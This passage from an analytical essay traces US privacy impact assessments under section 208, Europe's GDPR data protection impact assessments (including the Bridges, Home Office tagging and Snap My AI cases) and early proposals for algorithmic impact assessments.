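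Clarke advocated PIAs as well as writing their history. In *A History of Privacy Impact Assessments* (2004), he recalls discussing the term with colleagues in the mid-1980s as a way to make agencies and companies face the effects of their technology. His 2009 article lists eight features that distinguish a PIA from lesser exercises.

| Feature of a PIA | What the exercise is without it |
|---|---|
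| It concerns one project | A general privacy strategy |
| It happens before or during design | A privacy audit |
| It covers people's bodies, behaviour and communications as well as their data | A data privacy assessment |
| It considers the interests of the people affected, at least through representatives | An internal risk or cost-benefit study |
| It compares the project with public needs and expectations as well as the law | A legal compliance check |
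| It looks for solutions as well as problems | A list of privacy issues |
| It gives more weight to learning and redesign than to the final document | A carefully worded statement |
| Senior managers think hard about it | A checklist for junior staff or lawyers |

### Section 208 and its guidance

Congress made privacy impact assessments compulsory in section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002. An agency must complete one before it develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people, and before it starts a new electronic collection of such information from ten or more people outside the federal government.

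The Act requires the agency to address seven topics: what information it will collect, why, how it will use the information, with whom it will share it, any chance people have to consent, how it will keep the information secure, and whether it is creating a "system of records" under the Privacy Act of 1974, an older law on government files. An agency can cover all seven by describing the system it has already chosen, without considering whether a less intrusive one would do.

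The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' spending plans, partly filled this gap. Bolten (2003), in *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act*, told agencies to identify the choices they made because of the assessment. For major systems, they also had to analyse alternatives, ways to reduce the risks of each, and the reasons for the final design. For simple, routine databases, they could use a checklist.

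The agency's chief information officer, or an equivalent official, reviews the PIA. Under the guidance, the reviewer can't be the person buying the system or the person who wrote the assessment. The agency then publishes the PIA "if practicable", and can withhold it to protect security or sensitive information. If the agency is requesting money for the system, it also sends OMB a copy.

Bolten's guidance did not require assessments for national security systems, minor changes that create no new privacy risk, or systems that hold information only about government employees and contractors. It also defined an "individual" as a US citizen or permanent resident, so agencies could decide whether to assess a system for foreign visitors.

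Congress modelled the privacy impact assessment (PIA) loosely on the environmental impact statement (EIS). The table compares the two as they stood in 2003, when the Council on Environmental Quality's rules still applied to every agency's EIS.

| Feature | EIS | PIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A major federal action that significantly affects the environment | A new system or electronic collection involving identifiable people |
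| Alternatives | Required by the Act | Absent from the Act; required by guidance, chiefly for major systems |
| Outside experts | The agency must consult other expert agencies | No such duty |
| Public comment | The agency publishes a draft and answers comments | No such duty |
| Publication | Required | Required "if practicable" |
| Duty to choose the least harmful option | None | None |
| Work after approval | No general duty to monitor | The agency must update the PIA when changes create new risks |
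| Right to sue in the Act itself | None | None |

The PIA improved on the EIS in one respect. If an agency merges two databases, even long after building them, Bolten's guidance treats the merger as a reason for a new or updated assessment. This still falls short of monitoring, because the agency need not check whether its original predictions were right.

Public comment is the clearest loss in the transfer. Under the environmental rules, outsiders saw a draft while the agency could still change its plans. Section 208 gives them no such chance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, requested draft PIAs for an airline passenger screening system, but in 2006 a federal court held that the drafts were "predecisional" and therefore exempt from the freedom of information law. This allowed the agency to withhold them during the period when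 public comment could still have influenced its plans.

Lawsuits are a different case, because NEPA had no enforcement clause for Congress to leave out. People who object to a missing PIA can try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, as NEPA plaintiffs do. But by 2002 Congress had three decades of evidence that court review had made agencies take the EIS seriously. It copied the duty to write a report and assigned oversight to OMB, but did nothing to ensure that anyone could sue.

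Clarke described federal PIAs, including those at the Department of Homeland Security, as PIAs "in name only" and as legal compliance checklists in practice. OMB's definition partly supports him. *Promoting Information Privacy Sec208* defines a PIA as a description of how an agency ensures compliance with law and policy, though it adds that the analysis should show where protecting privacy requires a change to the system.

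### Early compliance

The first detailed study of PIAs in practice was *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, by the Berkeley law professors Bamberger and Mulligan (2008). It began with the agencies' own figures for fiscal year 2006, which showed that 16% of the systems that required a PIA had no complete or current one, and that 12% of agencies still lacked written procedures for every part of the process.

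The share of covered systems without a compliant PIA varied widely among agencies. It was 17% at the Department of Transportation, 43% at the Office of Personnel Management, 50% at the Environmental Protection Agency, 52% at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 63% at the Department of Defense and 76% at the Department of Homeland Security.

These figures may overstate compliance. The State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its covered systems and the housing department for 254%, because some agencies interpreted the terms differently. The State Department also listed PIAs on its website but had not posted half of them. The figures don't measure the quality of the PIAs either, and auditors found agencies whose PIAs for data-mining projects did not adequately cover the topics in the Act.

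OMB could have pressed agencies to do better, much as the Council on Environmental Quality had done for the EIS. Under President Bill Clinton, OMB had a chief counsellor for privacy, Peter Swire, who regarded OMB's review process as a critical point for setting privacy policy across agencies. President George W. Bush did not keep the post, and responsibility for privacy went to a policy analyst with little authority to challenge an agency. OMB also encouraged agencies to publish their PIAs only after settling their budgets. Congress also paid little attention to PIAs. Bamberger and Mulligan searched ten years of the Congressional Record, found 49 mentions of PIAs, and identified only two hearings that discussed them at any length.

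### Two departments and the same radio chip

Bamberger and Mulligan then compared two departments that planned to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips in travel documents. Scanners can read these chips without touching them. Both departments were subject to the same Act and guidance, and neither faced much pressure from OMB.

The State Department wanted every US passport to contain a chip holding the printed personal details and a digital photograph. The danger was "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the owner's knowledge. A criminal or terrorist might only need to learn that the passport's carrier was American. Officials had discussed skimming by January 2003, but the department did not order tests until February 2005, several months after it completed the privacy impact assessment.

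That PIA was one and a half pages long and had seven paragraphs. It did not mention RFID, identify any privacy risk or compare alternatives. In the proposed rule of February 2005, the department rejected encryption on the grounds that the chip held the same information as the printed page. Bamberger and Mulligan thought it quite possible that nobody had ever carried out a full assessment.

Homeland Security planned to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry when they cross a land border, under a programme called US-VISIT. The chip would hold only a number, which officials could match to a record in a database. The article's introduction gives the total length of the department's two PIAs as 48 single-spaced pages, but the lengths it gives later, eight and 33 pages, add up to 41. The PIAs described the system's design and data flows, and listed each privacy threat and the response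 to it in charts. The department's privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, and some of their concerns influenced later PIAs and the system's design.

Homeland Security conducted privacy impact assessments of US-VISIT although OMB's guidance did not require them for information about foreigners. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a privacy group, called the first assessment a model for other security systems.

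Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to three things, the most important being an independent and senior privacy officer. The law that created Homeland Security gave it the first such post that Congress had required at a federal agency. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who filled it, reported directly to the department's secretary, Tom Ridge, and kept both the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. At the State Department, formal responsibility belonged to the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties, and that post was vacant for more than a year after May 2005.

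Expertise also mattered. Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who knew how government worked, and she placed privacy officers inside the operating units. A specialist who works alongside engineers can suggest design changes, such as a different chip, before the hardware is bought. Privacy offices elsewhere had usually grown out of offices that handled records requests, and their staff knew more about legal notices than about system design.

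The last factor was outside scrutiny. Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up an advisory committee of privacy and security experts, most of them from business and universities. The committee questioned officials from across the department. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research on why this might help. People who must justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know tend to anticipate objections and become more willing to change their minds.

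This account closely resembles Serge Taylor's explanation of how the EIS worked, in which an agency's specialists relied on outside critics who might sue. Kelly had no threat of lawsuits to rely on, so she used reports to Congress, the press and her own committee.

### Testing the explanation

The comparison covers only two cases, and part of it doesn't fit the dates. Both US-VISIT assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan cite are from 2004, but Homeland Security didn't announce the advisory committee's first members until February 2005. The committee may have improved later work on the programme, but it can't explain the quality of those two assessments.

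Outside pressure may have come from Congress instead. In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, publicly accused Homeland Security of violating the PIA requirement in US-VISIT. The department had published its first assessment of the programme by early February 2004. Lieberman's complaint gave the staff a strong reason to use their skill, although it does not explain how they came to have it.

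US-VISIT collected fingerprints or similar data from visitors and stored them in a central database, whereas the passport chip mostly repeated what was on the page. The Act requires an assessment to match the size and sensitivity of the system, so a longer one was appropriate for US-VISIT. But that doesn't excuse the State Department for leaving out a risk that its own officials had discussed.

Homeland Security dropped the border chips in February 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process greatly helped to expose the programme's faults, but they cite no document or witness to show it. A simpler explanation is that the chips had proved unreliable in tests at five border crossings and could not do the job Congress had set. A chip in a paper form could show that the form had left the country, but not that the visitor had. Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor, said he ended the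 programme because it failed to meet its main objective.

The State Department, whose PIA was far worse, made substantial changes to protect privacy. The final passport had shielding in the cover, a lock that let only authorised readers access the data, and encryption. These changes followed criticism of the proposed rule, on which the public had a legal right to comment. The comment process achieved part of what the PIA should have, but late. The launch slipped by a year, and the department never properly considered whether a passport needed a radio chip at all.

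The study is therefore good evidence that staff and leadership affect the quality of a PIA, but weak evidence that a good PIA changes the outcome. It also shows that the arrangement was fragile. Chertoff moved authority to a central policy office, and after Kelly resigned, the privacy post was empty for ten months. Her successor, Hugo Teufel, had weaker ties to the privacy profession. The 76% figure comes from this period, though even a strong office might have struggled to cover a department that Congress had just assembled from many older agencies.

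### Attempts to enforce the duty in court

In 2008 Bamberger and Mulligan found no court challenges to a PIA. EPIC later brought several. Some of these suits sought records and could at least reveal that an assessment did not exist. A 2015 suit against the Drug Enforcement Administration produced no PIA for its national licence plate reader programme, or for a programme that gave police access to billions of telephone records.

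Other suits tried to stop an agency from collecting data until it had written a PIA. In 2017 EPIC sued a presidential commission on election integrity that had asked the states for voter records. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that EPIC lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs for a federal court to hear a case. The court reasoned that Section 208 protects the privacy of individuals, and that EPIC was an organisation with no voter record of its own.

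EPIC then tried to establish standing through its members. In *EPIC v. Commerce* (2019), it challenged the Census Bureau's plan to ask about citizenship without an adequate PIA. The same appeals court again found no standing. It held that the lack of an assessment did not in itself injure anyone, and that the members had not shown that the Bureau was likely to expose their answers.

These rulings help to explain why the PIA did not develop as the EIS did. Somebody who fishes in a river can show a judge how a dam would harm them, but somebody whose name is in a database can rarely prove that anyone will misuse the data, and may not know the database exists. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, the transfer was inappropriate as well as incomplete, because Congress moved the instrument to a field where lawsuits, its main source of enforcement, worked badly.

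EPIC nevertheless claims in *Privacy Impact Assessments* that its suit led the election commission to suspend data collection and later delete the data, and that another suit blocked a Homeland Security system for monitoring journalists. As with NEPA, a lawsuit may achieve something through the trouble and publicity it causes, even when the plaintiff loses. But EPIC is describing its own cases, and other factors often contributed. For example, the Census Bureau dropped the citizenship question after the Supreme Court ruled against the government in a separate case.

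EPIC itself does not think lawsuits are enough. It told OMB that courts had generally rejected its standing and that too many assessments were missing for one organisation to pursue them all (EPIC, 2024). Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, ran a programme that tracked migrants with ankle monitors and telephone apps for nearly 20 years without a separate PIA, claiming that an assessment of another system covered it. The Postal Inspection Service watched protesters' social media accounts through a programme that became public only through a leak to a journalist. A PIA would have disclosed the programme, and without one nobody outside knew there was anything to challenge.

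### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly criticised PIAs since the Act took effect. In 2007 it reported that Homeland Security had not assessed the privacy risks of a data-mining tool called ADVISE and might have to add protections later at greater cost.

GAO's *Dedicated Leadership Can Improve Programs and Address Challenges* (2022) gives the broadest picture, drawing on a survey of privacy officials at 24 large agencies. Of these agencies, 22 said PIAs were generally useful for managing privacy risks, 20 said they helped shape the design of systems, and 18 said they informed the public.

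The answers about practice were less encouraging. Only six agencies said they always began a PIA early enough to affect decisions about a system. Twelve said they were only sometimes aware of all the systems that needed one, and another said it never was. Twelve agencies said their privacy staff could only sometimes hold other officials accountable for starting a PIA on time, and one said its staff never could.

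PIAs seem unlikely to regularly influence design at 20 agencies if only six always start them in time. Both survey answers could be true if a PIA occasionally changes a system and officials remember those occasions. But the officials who answered were responsible for PIAs and had reason to think well of them. The survey contains no independent measure of how many designs changed.

Some agencies lose track of systems because employees can start using new software without a formal approval that would alert the privacy office. GAO found in 2021 that 13 of 14 agencies did not know which non-federal facial recognition systems their employees were using. An agency may also publish a PIA that omits the most sensitive part of a system. According to CyberScoop, members of Congress asked why an Internal Revenue Service assessment had not covered facial recognition.

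GAO also found that half of the 24 agencies had made their chief information officer, or that officer's deputy, the senior official for privacy. The chief information officer also normally reviews PIAs under section 208 and is usually responsible for getting computer systems running. That gives the reviewer a strong incentive to approve systems, and no outside body can correct a lenient review.

The auditors recommended that Congress consider requiring every agency to have a senior official dedicated to privacy. Homeland Security and the Justice Department, which already had such officials by law, generally had thorough policies for complying with privacy rules and coordinating with other offices. This fits Bamberger and Mulligan's view that a strong privacy officer matters, although an agency can have a thorough policy and still do poorly in practice. In its comments to OMB, EPIC asked for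 a simpler rule that would bar agencies from switching on a system before completing its PIA. Ontario has had a similar rule since 1998 and requires a completed PIA before cabinet can approve a government technology project.

### The disputes of 2025

In January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, began testing a system that could send email to nearly every federal employee from a single address. Several employees sued under pseudonyms, alleging that OPM had not completed a PIA. In the *Plaintiffs' Emergency Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), filed on February 4, they asked the court to stop the system until OPM published one.

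The employees' first motion led OPM to produce the missing assessment, but the system was already running, so the assessment could do little to influence its design. The employees considered it inadequate and asked for a "legally sufficient" PIA in the *Plaintiffs' Renewed Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order*.

Judge Randolph Moss refused to stop the system on February 17. Law360's *TRO Denied In Federal Workers' Privacy Suit Over OPM 'Test' Emails* (2025) reports that he found the employees had not shown that irreparable injury was likely. He noted that they wanted to protect their work email addresses, not tax or medical records. In December he dismissed the claims for lack of standing. According to MLex's *US OPM wins dismissal of employees' claims over unsecured data collection* (2025), the named employees had not alleged sending any sensitive information in reply to the emails.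 The court therefore never had to decide whether OPM's assessment was good enough.

The case was one of many about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk whose staff sought access to databases across the government. Reason's *In DOGE Lawsuit, Judge Declines To Block White House Emailing Federal Employees* counted nearly a dozen suits over that access within several weeks, most based on procedural requirements in privacy law.

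Plaintiffs did better with the older Privacy Act, which restricts how agencies disclose people's records. In *Opinion and Order*, Cote (2025) considered a suit in which current and former federal employees and their unions alleged that OPM had improperly disclosed their data to people associated with DOGE. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers in The Jackpot's *Our Privacy Act Lawsuit Against DOGE and OPM*, the judge let the suit proceed because the alleged harm resembled intrusion upon seclusion, a long-established ground for suing over an invasion of privacy.

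The two laws let a plaintiff object to different things. GAO's *Alternatives Exist for Enhancing Protection of Personally Identifiable Information* (2008) pointed out that section 208 applies to more personal information than the Privacy Act but lacks that act's specific limits on how agencies collect, keep and share it. The employees could object under the Privacy Act that OPM had shown their files to people who had no right to see them, but under section 208 they could object only that OPM had not properly studied the risk.

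## Europe's data protection impact assessment, 2016 to 2026

Unlike section 208, the European version of the privacy impact assessment is backed by a regulator with power over the organisation that writes the assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), took effect in May 2018. Its Article 35 requires both private companies and public bodies to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky uses of personal data.

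A 1995 EU law generally required organisations to notify a regulator when they used personal data. According to the GDPR's preamble, this paperwork cost money and did not always improve protection. The EU dropped the requirement and focused on high-risk projects. As a result, regulators no longer hear about most projects, and each organisation makes the first judgement about whether its project is high-risk.

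### How Articles 35 and 36 work

The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must complete a DPIA before it starts any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains in *When do we need to do a DPIA* that the controller has to consider both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

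Article 35 always requires a DPIA for three kinds of project: extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators must publish lists of other kinds that need one.

A DPIA has four compulsory parts. Suppose a supermarket wants cameras that recognise known shoplifters. It must describe whose faces the cameras will scan and why. It must assess whether the scanning is necessary and proportionate, which should make it consider whether security guards would be enough. It must assess the risks to customers, such as a false accusation. Finally, it must set out measures to reduce those risks.

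The controller must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. It must seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate", but it can limit this consultation in order to protect commercial interests or security. The supermarket therefore decides whether asking its customers is appropriate.

If the DPIA shows that the risk will stay high despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice, can extend this by six weeks, and can ban the project. A controller that breaks Article 35, which requires the DPIA, or Article 36 risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

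| Feature | US PIA under section 208 | European DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must write one | Federal agencies | Public bodies and private companies |
| Trigger | A new system or electronic collection involving identifiable people | Processing likely to result in a high risk |
| Alternatives | Required by guidance, chiefly for major systems | No explicit duty, but the controller must assess necessity and proportionality |
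| Views of affected people | No duty | Required "where appropriate" |
| Outside review | OMB receives a copy with funding requests | The regulator can demand any DPIA, and the controller must consult it if high risk remains |
| Sanctions | None in the Act | Fines and orders to stop |
| Publication | Required "if practicable" | No general duty |
| Later review | Required when changes create new risks | Required at least when the risk changes |

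The EU therefore gave the assessment a much stronger forum but made it less visible. A European company can keep its DPIA private until a regulator asks for it, although regulators encourage organisations to publish at least a summary.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The best-known court ruling on a DPIA concerns South Wales Police, who began testing live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and deleted any that did not match. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the police scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people who were not on a watchlist.

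Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He sued with support from the campaign group Liberty and lost in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled for him on three of his five grounds.

The judges ruled for him on three grounds. They held that the force had violated his right to privacy because its rules gave individual officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the court had no clear evidence that it was. Finally, the judges found that the DPIA was deficient.

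Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the British counterpart of Article 35 for police work, required the force to write that DPIA. The Information Commissioner joined the case and argued that the force had neglected the danger of false matches and bias. But in its full judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal treated those two complaints as outside the ground of appeal. It also rejected some of the other criticisms, since the police had described how the system worked and recognised that it affected privacy.

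The DPIA failed because its writers had concluded that the police would respect the right to privacy if they used the cameras as planned, and the court had just decided otherwise. A careful DPIA could fail in the same way if its legal conclusion was wrong, so Bridges is a weak precedent on how thorough an assessment must be. But it shows that a court will examine a DPIA's content as well as check that one exists, which is some evidence against the drift towards deference that Edelman found in employment law.

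The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully but did not ban the cameras, and the force did not appeal. The judges also found that the benefits of the two deployments outweighed the effect on Bridges, so the police could hope to use the cameras lawfully under clearer rules.

The Court of Appeal described the effect on Bridges as negligible, and the software had probably deleted his image almost at once. A US court would probably have asked what injury the missing analysis had caused him. He could get a ruling in the UK because he had a right to privacy that he could assert directly against the police, and he challenged the DPIA alongside that claim. Like the opponents of American dams, he also needed an organisation willing to support a long case.

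### GPS tags for migrants

Most people will never take a DPIA to court, so the regulator's own cases matter more. In 2022 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, began a pilot that put GPS ankle tags on up to 600 migrants on immigration bail. It wanted to know whether tags could replace detention and help it stay in contact with asylum claimants. The campaign group Privacy International complained, and the ICO took up the matter that August.

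In March 2024 the regulator announced that the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive it is to track somebody around the clock, which can reveal their religion, sexuality or state of health (ICO, 2024). The Home Office had also not considered how tagging might affect people who had made a dangerous journey or spoke little English, and it could not show that it had considered less intrusive methods. The last finding suggests that the necessity test can partly substitute for the missing duty to compare alternatives, at least when a regulator insists on the test.

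The ICO ordered the Home Office to rewrite its policies and privacy information for the data it still held, and warned that repeating the scheme on the same basis would break the law. The pilot had ended in December 2023, so the order could improve the handling of old location records, but the tagged migrants had already been under surveillance. The department rejected the finding that it had failed to address the privacy risks (Trendall, 2024, *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds*).

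EPIC could do little about the American programme for tracking migrants, but a similar complaint in Britain led to a binding order in about a year and a half. This is a gain from adding a regulator, although the order came too late to change the pilot.

### Snap's chatbot

The most detailed public record of a regulator examining a DPIA is the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) on Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat. In January 2023 Snap began considering a chatbot called My AI, built on OpenAI's language models. Snap completed its first DPIA on February 24 and launched the chatbot for paying subscribers three days later. Over the next seven weeks, about 35% of My AI's daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17.

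Snap opened the chatbot to all UK users on April 19, one day before meeting the ICO to discuss it. When the ICO informally asked for the DPIA, Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and that the company would rather not share it yet. The ICO had to issue a formal notice to get it.

Snap eventually supplied four versions of its assessment, all written between February and May 2023. Each had a table that rated the risks in single words, without giving reasons. Every version rated the risk to teenagers as still "high" after Snap's safeguards and recorded that Snap had "accepted" it. If that rating was right, Article 36 required Snap to consult the regulator before launch, which Snap had not done.

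In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found, in a preliminary notice, that Snap had broken both articles. It proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced an acceptable DPIA. In November Snap sent a fifth version that explained much more fully how data moved between Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. Snap also gave reasons for each risk rating and assessed the risks to teenagers separately.

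Snap said the word "high" was a clerical error. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had rated the remaining risk as medium at meetings in February, but somebody had recorded it wrongly and nobody had caught the mistake in later versions of the assessment. The ICO remarked that Snap had described its process as rigorous but repeated an important error four times. It still accepted the explanation, found no breach of Article 36, and closed the case in May 2024 without an order or a fine.

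The threat did affect the product. Snap had removed a warning against sharing sensitive information from the notice that new users saw, without giving a reason in its DPIAs. In December 2023, after the ICO's preliminary notice, Snap changed the user notice again to discourage people from sharing such information. It also let parents turn off the chatbot on a teenager's account. We can't be sure that Snap made every change because of the ICO, but it rewrote its DPIA within seven weeks of learning that it might have to switch My AI off.

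The case is less encouraging about timing, because My AI ran for almost nine months before Snap had a DPIA that the ICO accepted, and Snap paid no penalty for the delay. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told companies to deal with such risks before bringing products to market. A company that compares this warning with the outcome might reasonably decide to launch first and improve its DPIA later if asked.

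Snap's error also exposes a fault in Article 36, which works only if a company reports against itself. A controller that rates a project's risk "high" must consult the regulator and wait for weeks, but it can avoid this and launch immediately by rating the risk "medium". The rule is therefore likely to produce few consultations, even if many projects are dangerous. The DPIA inherited this weakness from the environmental model, in which agencies use mitigated findings to avoid a full impact statement. As with Karkkainen's penalty default, the rule can still do some good if a company adds real safeguards to reduce the risk. But nobody outside the company normally checks whether it did so or only changed the rating.

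### Paper compliance and the case for secrecy

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the American law professor Ari Waldman applies Edelman's theory to privacy. He argues that much of privacy compliance consists of training sessions, audits and paper trails that stand in for actual protection. In his account, companies' compliance staff, and the vendors who sell them software, decide what the vague law requires. An engineer may then see a DPIA as a form to complete before launch, with little connection to the design.

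Snap's first four versions fit that description well. Waldman's research explains how DPIAs can become empty, but it doesn't measure how many do. Published cases don't show this either, because regulators investigate the projects that worry them. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, a 2024 review by Leonardo Iwaya and colleagues, found 45 studies of how organisations use privacy assessments, and only four were quantitative. There is too little evidence to say whether the average DPIA changes anything.

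Publication would let outsiders examine the documents. The main argument against it is that people write more honestly in private. An engineer who suspects that a chatbot will collect teenagers' secrets may say so in an internal document but leave it out of one that journalists and rival companies will read. A detailed description of a system's defences could also help an attacker. Snap made a similar argument when it first sent the ICO redacted DPIAs, saying that links to its internal documents could endanger its security.

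But nobody outside the company can tell a candid DPIA from an empty one. Snap said its detailed risk analysis was in those internal documents, but the DPIAs were cursory, and only a formal demand revealed this. Customers and campaigners had no power to make such a demand. They also could not have pointed out what the company had missed, whereas members of the public did so when they criticised the State Department's plans for passport chips.

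Keeping DPIAs secret from the public also does less for candour than its defenders suppose, because the regulator can demand one at any time. The most incriminating entry in Snap's DPIA was a rating of "high". Whatever the reason for that rating, other companies' lawyers can see that a frank one invites an investigation. A better compromise would be to publish a summary of the risks, the alternatives and the final decision, and to let the regulator see the technical details. Engineers would still face some pressure to soften their language, but outsiders would know that an assessment existed and what the company had decided to accept.

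### Reform in the EU and the UK

The European Commission proposed changes to the DPIA in November 2025 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. Each country's regulator currently publishes its own list of projects that need a DPIA and may also list projects that don't, so a company operating in several countries may have to check several lists. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would replace these national lists with EU-wide lists of both kinds and provide for a common template and method.

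The EU's data protection authorities broadly welcomed this. Their main objection, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, was that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, should control the lists and the template.

A shared list should make it harder for a company to overlook the duty or claim that it was unclear. The list of exempt projects will resemble the categorical exclusions under NEPA, so its effect will depend heavily on how broad the exemptions are. A common template would make DPIAs easier to compare, but it could encourage the box-ticking that Waldman describes. The recital that explains the DPIA changes in the June draft contains no duty to publish the assessments.

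The package would also rely more on organisations' own judgement of risk by requiring them to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to cause a high risk to people. If companies tend to underestimate the risks they create, regulators would learn of fewer breaches as well as fewer dangerous projects.

None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The final negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which may take some time (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Earlier in October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart, and the campaign group noyb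 counted over 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy (*Ranking*).

The UK kept the GDPR's rules on DPIAs when it left the EU. A bill from the last Conservative government would have weakened them by replacing the DPIA with a slimmer "assessment of high risk processing" and making consultation with the regulator optional. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, relaxed other data protection rules, including those on automated decisions, but kept the DPIA. The British text of Article 35 in EdLaw's *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, current to June 19, 2026, still requires an assessment before any high-risk processing begins.

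## Algorithmic impact assessments, 2015 to 2026

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) studies the effects of a system that makes or supports decisions about people. A privacy assessment can miss many of these effects. Software that predicts where crime will happen may hold no information about identifiable people, but it can still send police to the same poor neighbourhood every night. Between 2015 and 2018, American researchers published three proposals for assessing surveillance and automated decisions, and all three borrowed from the environmental impact statement (EIS).

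### Three proposals that borrowed from the EIS

*Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin, 2015) compares mass surveillance to pollution. A factory that fouls a river leaves other people to bear the harm, and so does a company that tracks everyone who walks past its sensors. Froomkin, a law professor, proposed that agencies and private companies publish a "Privacy Impact Notice" before starting any large project to watch people in public places or online. Like an environmental impact statement, the notice would not forbid anything, but people could sue if it was incomplete, and the project might have to wait while its owners corrected it. Froomkin knew this would be hard to achieve, since neither Congress nor the Supreme Court favoured new rights to sue.

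Froomkin also copied the ways of avoiding a full environmental impact statement (EIS). A camera operator who promised to delete old footage and not to index faces could avoid the full notice, much as a developer can avoid an EIS by promising to replace a wetland. Unlike the EIS, however, his scheme would require operators to report later on whether they had kept their promises. Each notice would also expire after perhaps five years, because a harmless camera can become a serious threat once storage is cheap and software can recognise faces. Froomkin expected this monitoring to be easier than environmental monitoring, since operators already hold the data an inspector would want.

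The second proposal concerned predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2017) called for police to write "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting such software. The federal rules then in force set six requirements for comparing alternatives in an environmental impact statement, and Selbst argued that five would transfer directly. The sixth, on alternatives outside the agency's jurisdiction, mostly did not apply to police forces.

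Under Selbst's proposal, a police force would compare several versions of the software, measuring how well each worked and how unequally it affected different racial groups. It would not have to explain why the results differed, which may be impossible for some algorithms. It would also have to consider not buying any version. Selbst insisted that the force do all this before spending any money, because officials who have already paid for a system tend to ask how to use it rather than whether to use it.

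The public would comment twice, first on what the study should cover and then on a draft. Selbst wanted courts to enforce the procedure and, to a limited extent, review the final choice. NEPA does not allow US courts that second kind of review. He recognised that court oversight would be difficult because judges usually defer to the police and there is no agreed standard of fairness for assessing the chosen software.

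The third proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), came from the AI Now Institute in New York and covered every kind of public agency. Agencies would publish a definition of "automated decision system" and a list of the systems they used or planned to use. They would assess each system's likely effects on different communities, invite public comment, and give outside researchers access to the system once it was running. People could complain to an oversight body or a court if an agency hid a system or assessed it badly. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues warned that an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget" without such oversight.

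New Orleans shows why the first step matters. The data company Palantir gave the city's police its software for free, so the deal drew less attention from the city council than a purchase would have. After journalists revealed the deal, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted the duty to apply regardless of how an agency obtained its software.

| Feature of the EIS | Froomkin (2015) | Selbst (2017) | AI Now (2018) |
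|---|---|---|---|
| Study before the decision | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Comparison of alternatives | Kept | Kept, including doing nothing | Not among the five key elements |
| Public comment | Kept | Kept, in two rounds | Kept |
| Challenge in court | Kept, with a new right to sue | Kept and strengthened | Kept, with an oversight body as another route |
| Private projects | Extended to those that need no federal permit | Left out | Left out |
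| Follow-up, generally missing from the EIS | Reports, and expiry after about five years | Noted as a weakness of the EIS | Renewal, for example every two years, and access for researchers |

All three proposals kept an outside forum, which the US privacy impact assessment had largely lost. The most important omission was in AI Now's proposal, which left out a comparison of alternatives. Without one, an agency may never learn that a simpler product would do less harm. But AI Now's outside researchers could test a system after it starts making decisions, which commenters on a draft cannot do.

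### Canada's scored questionnaire

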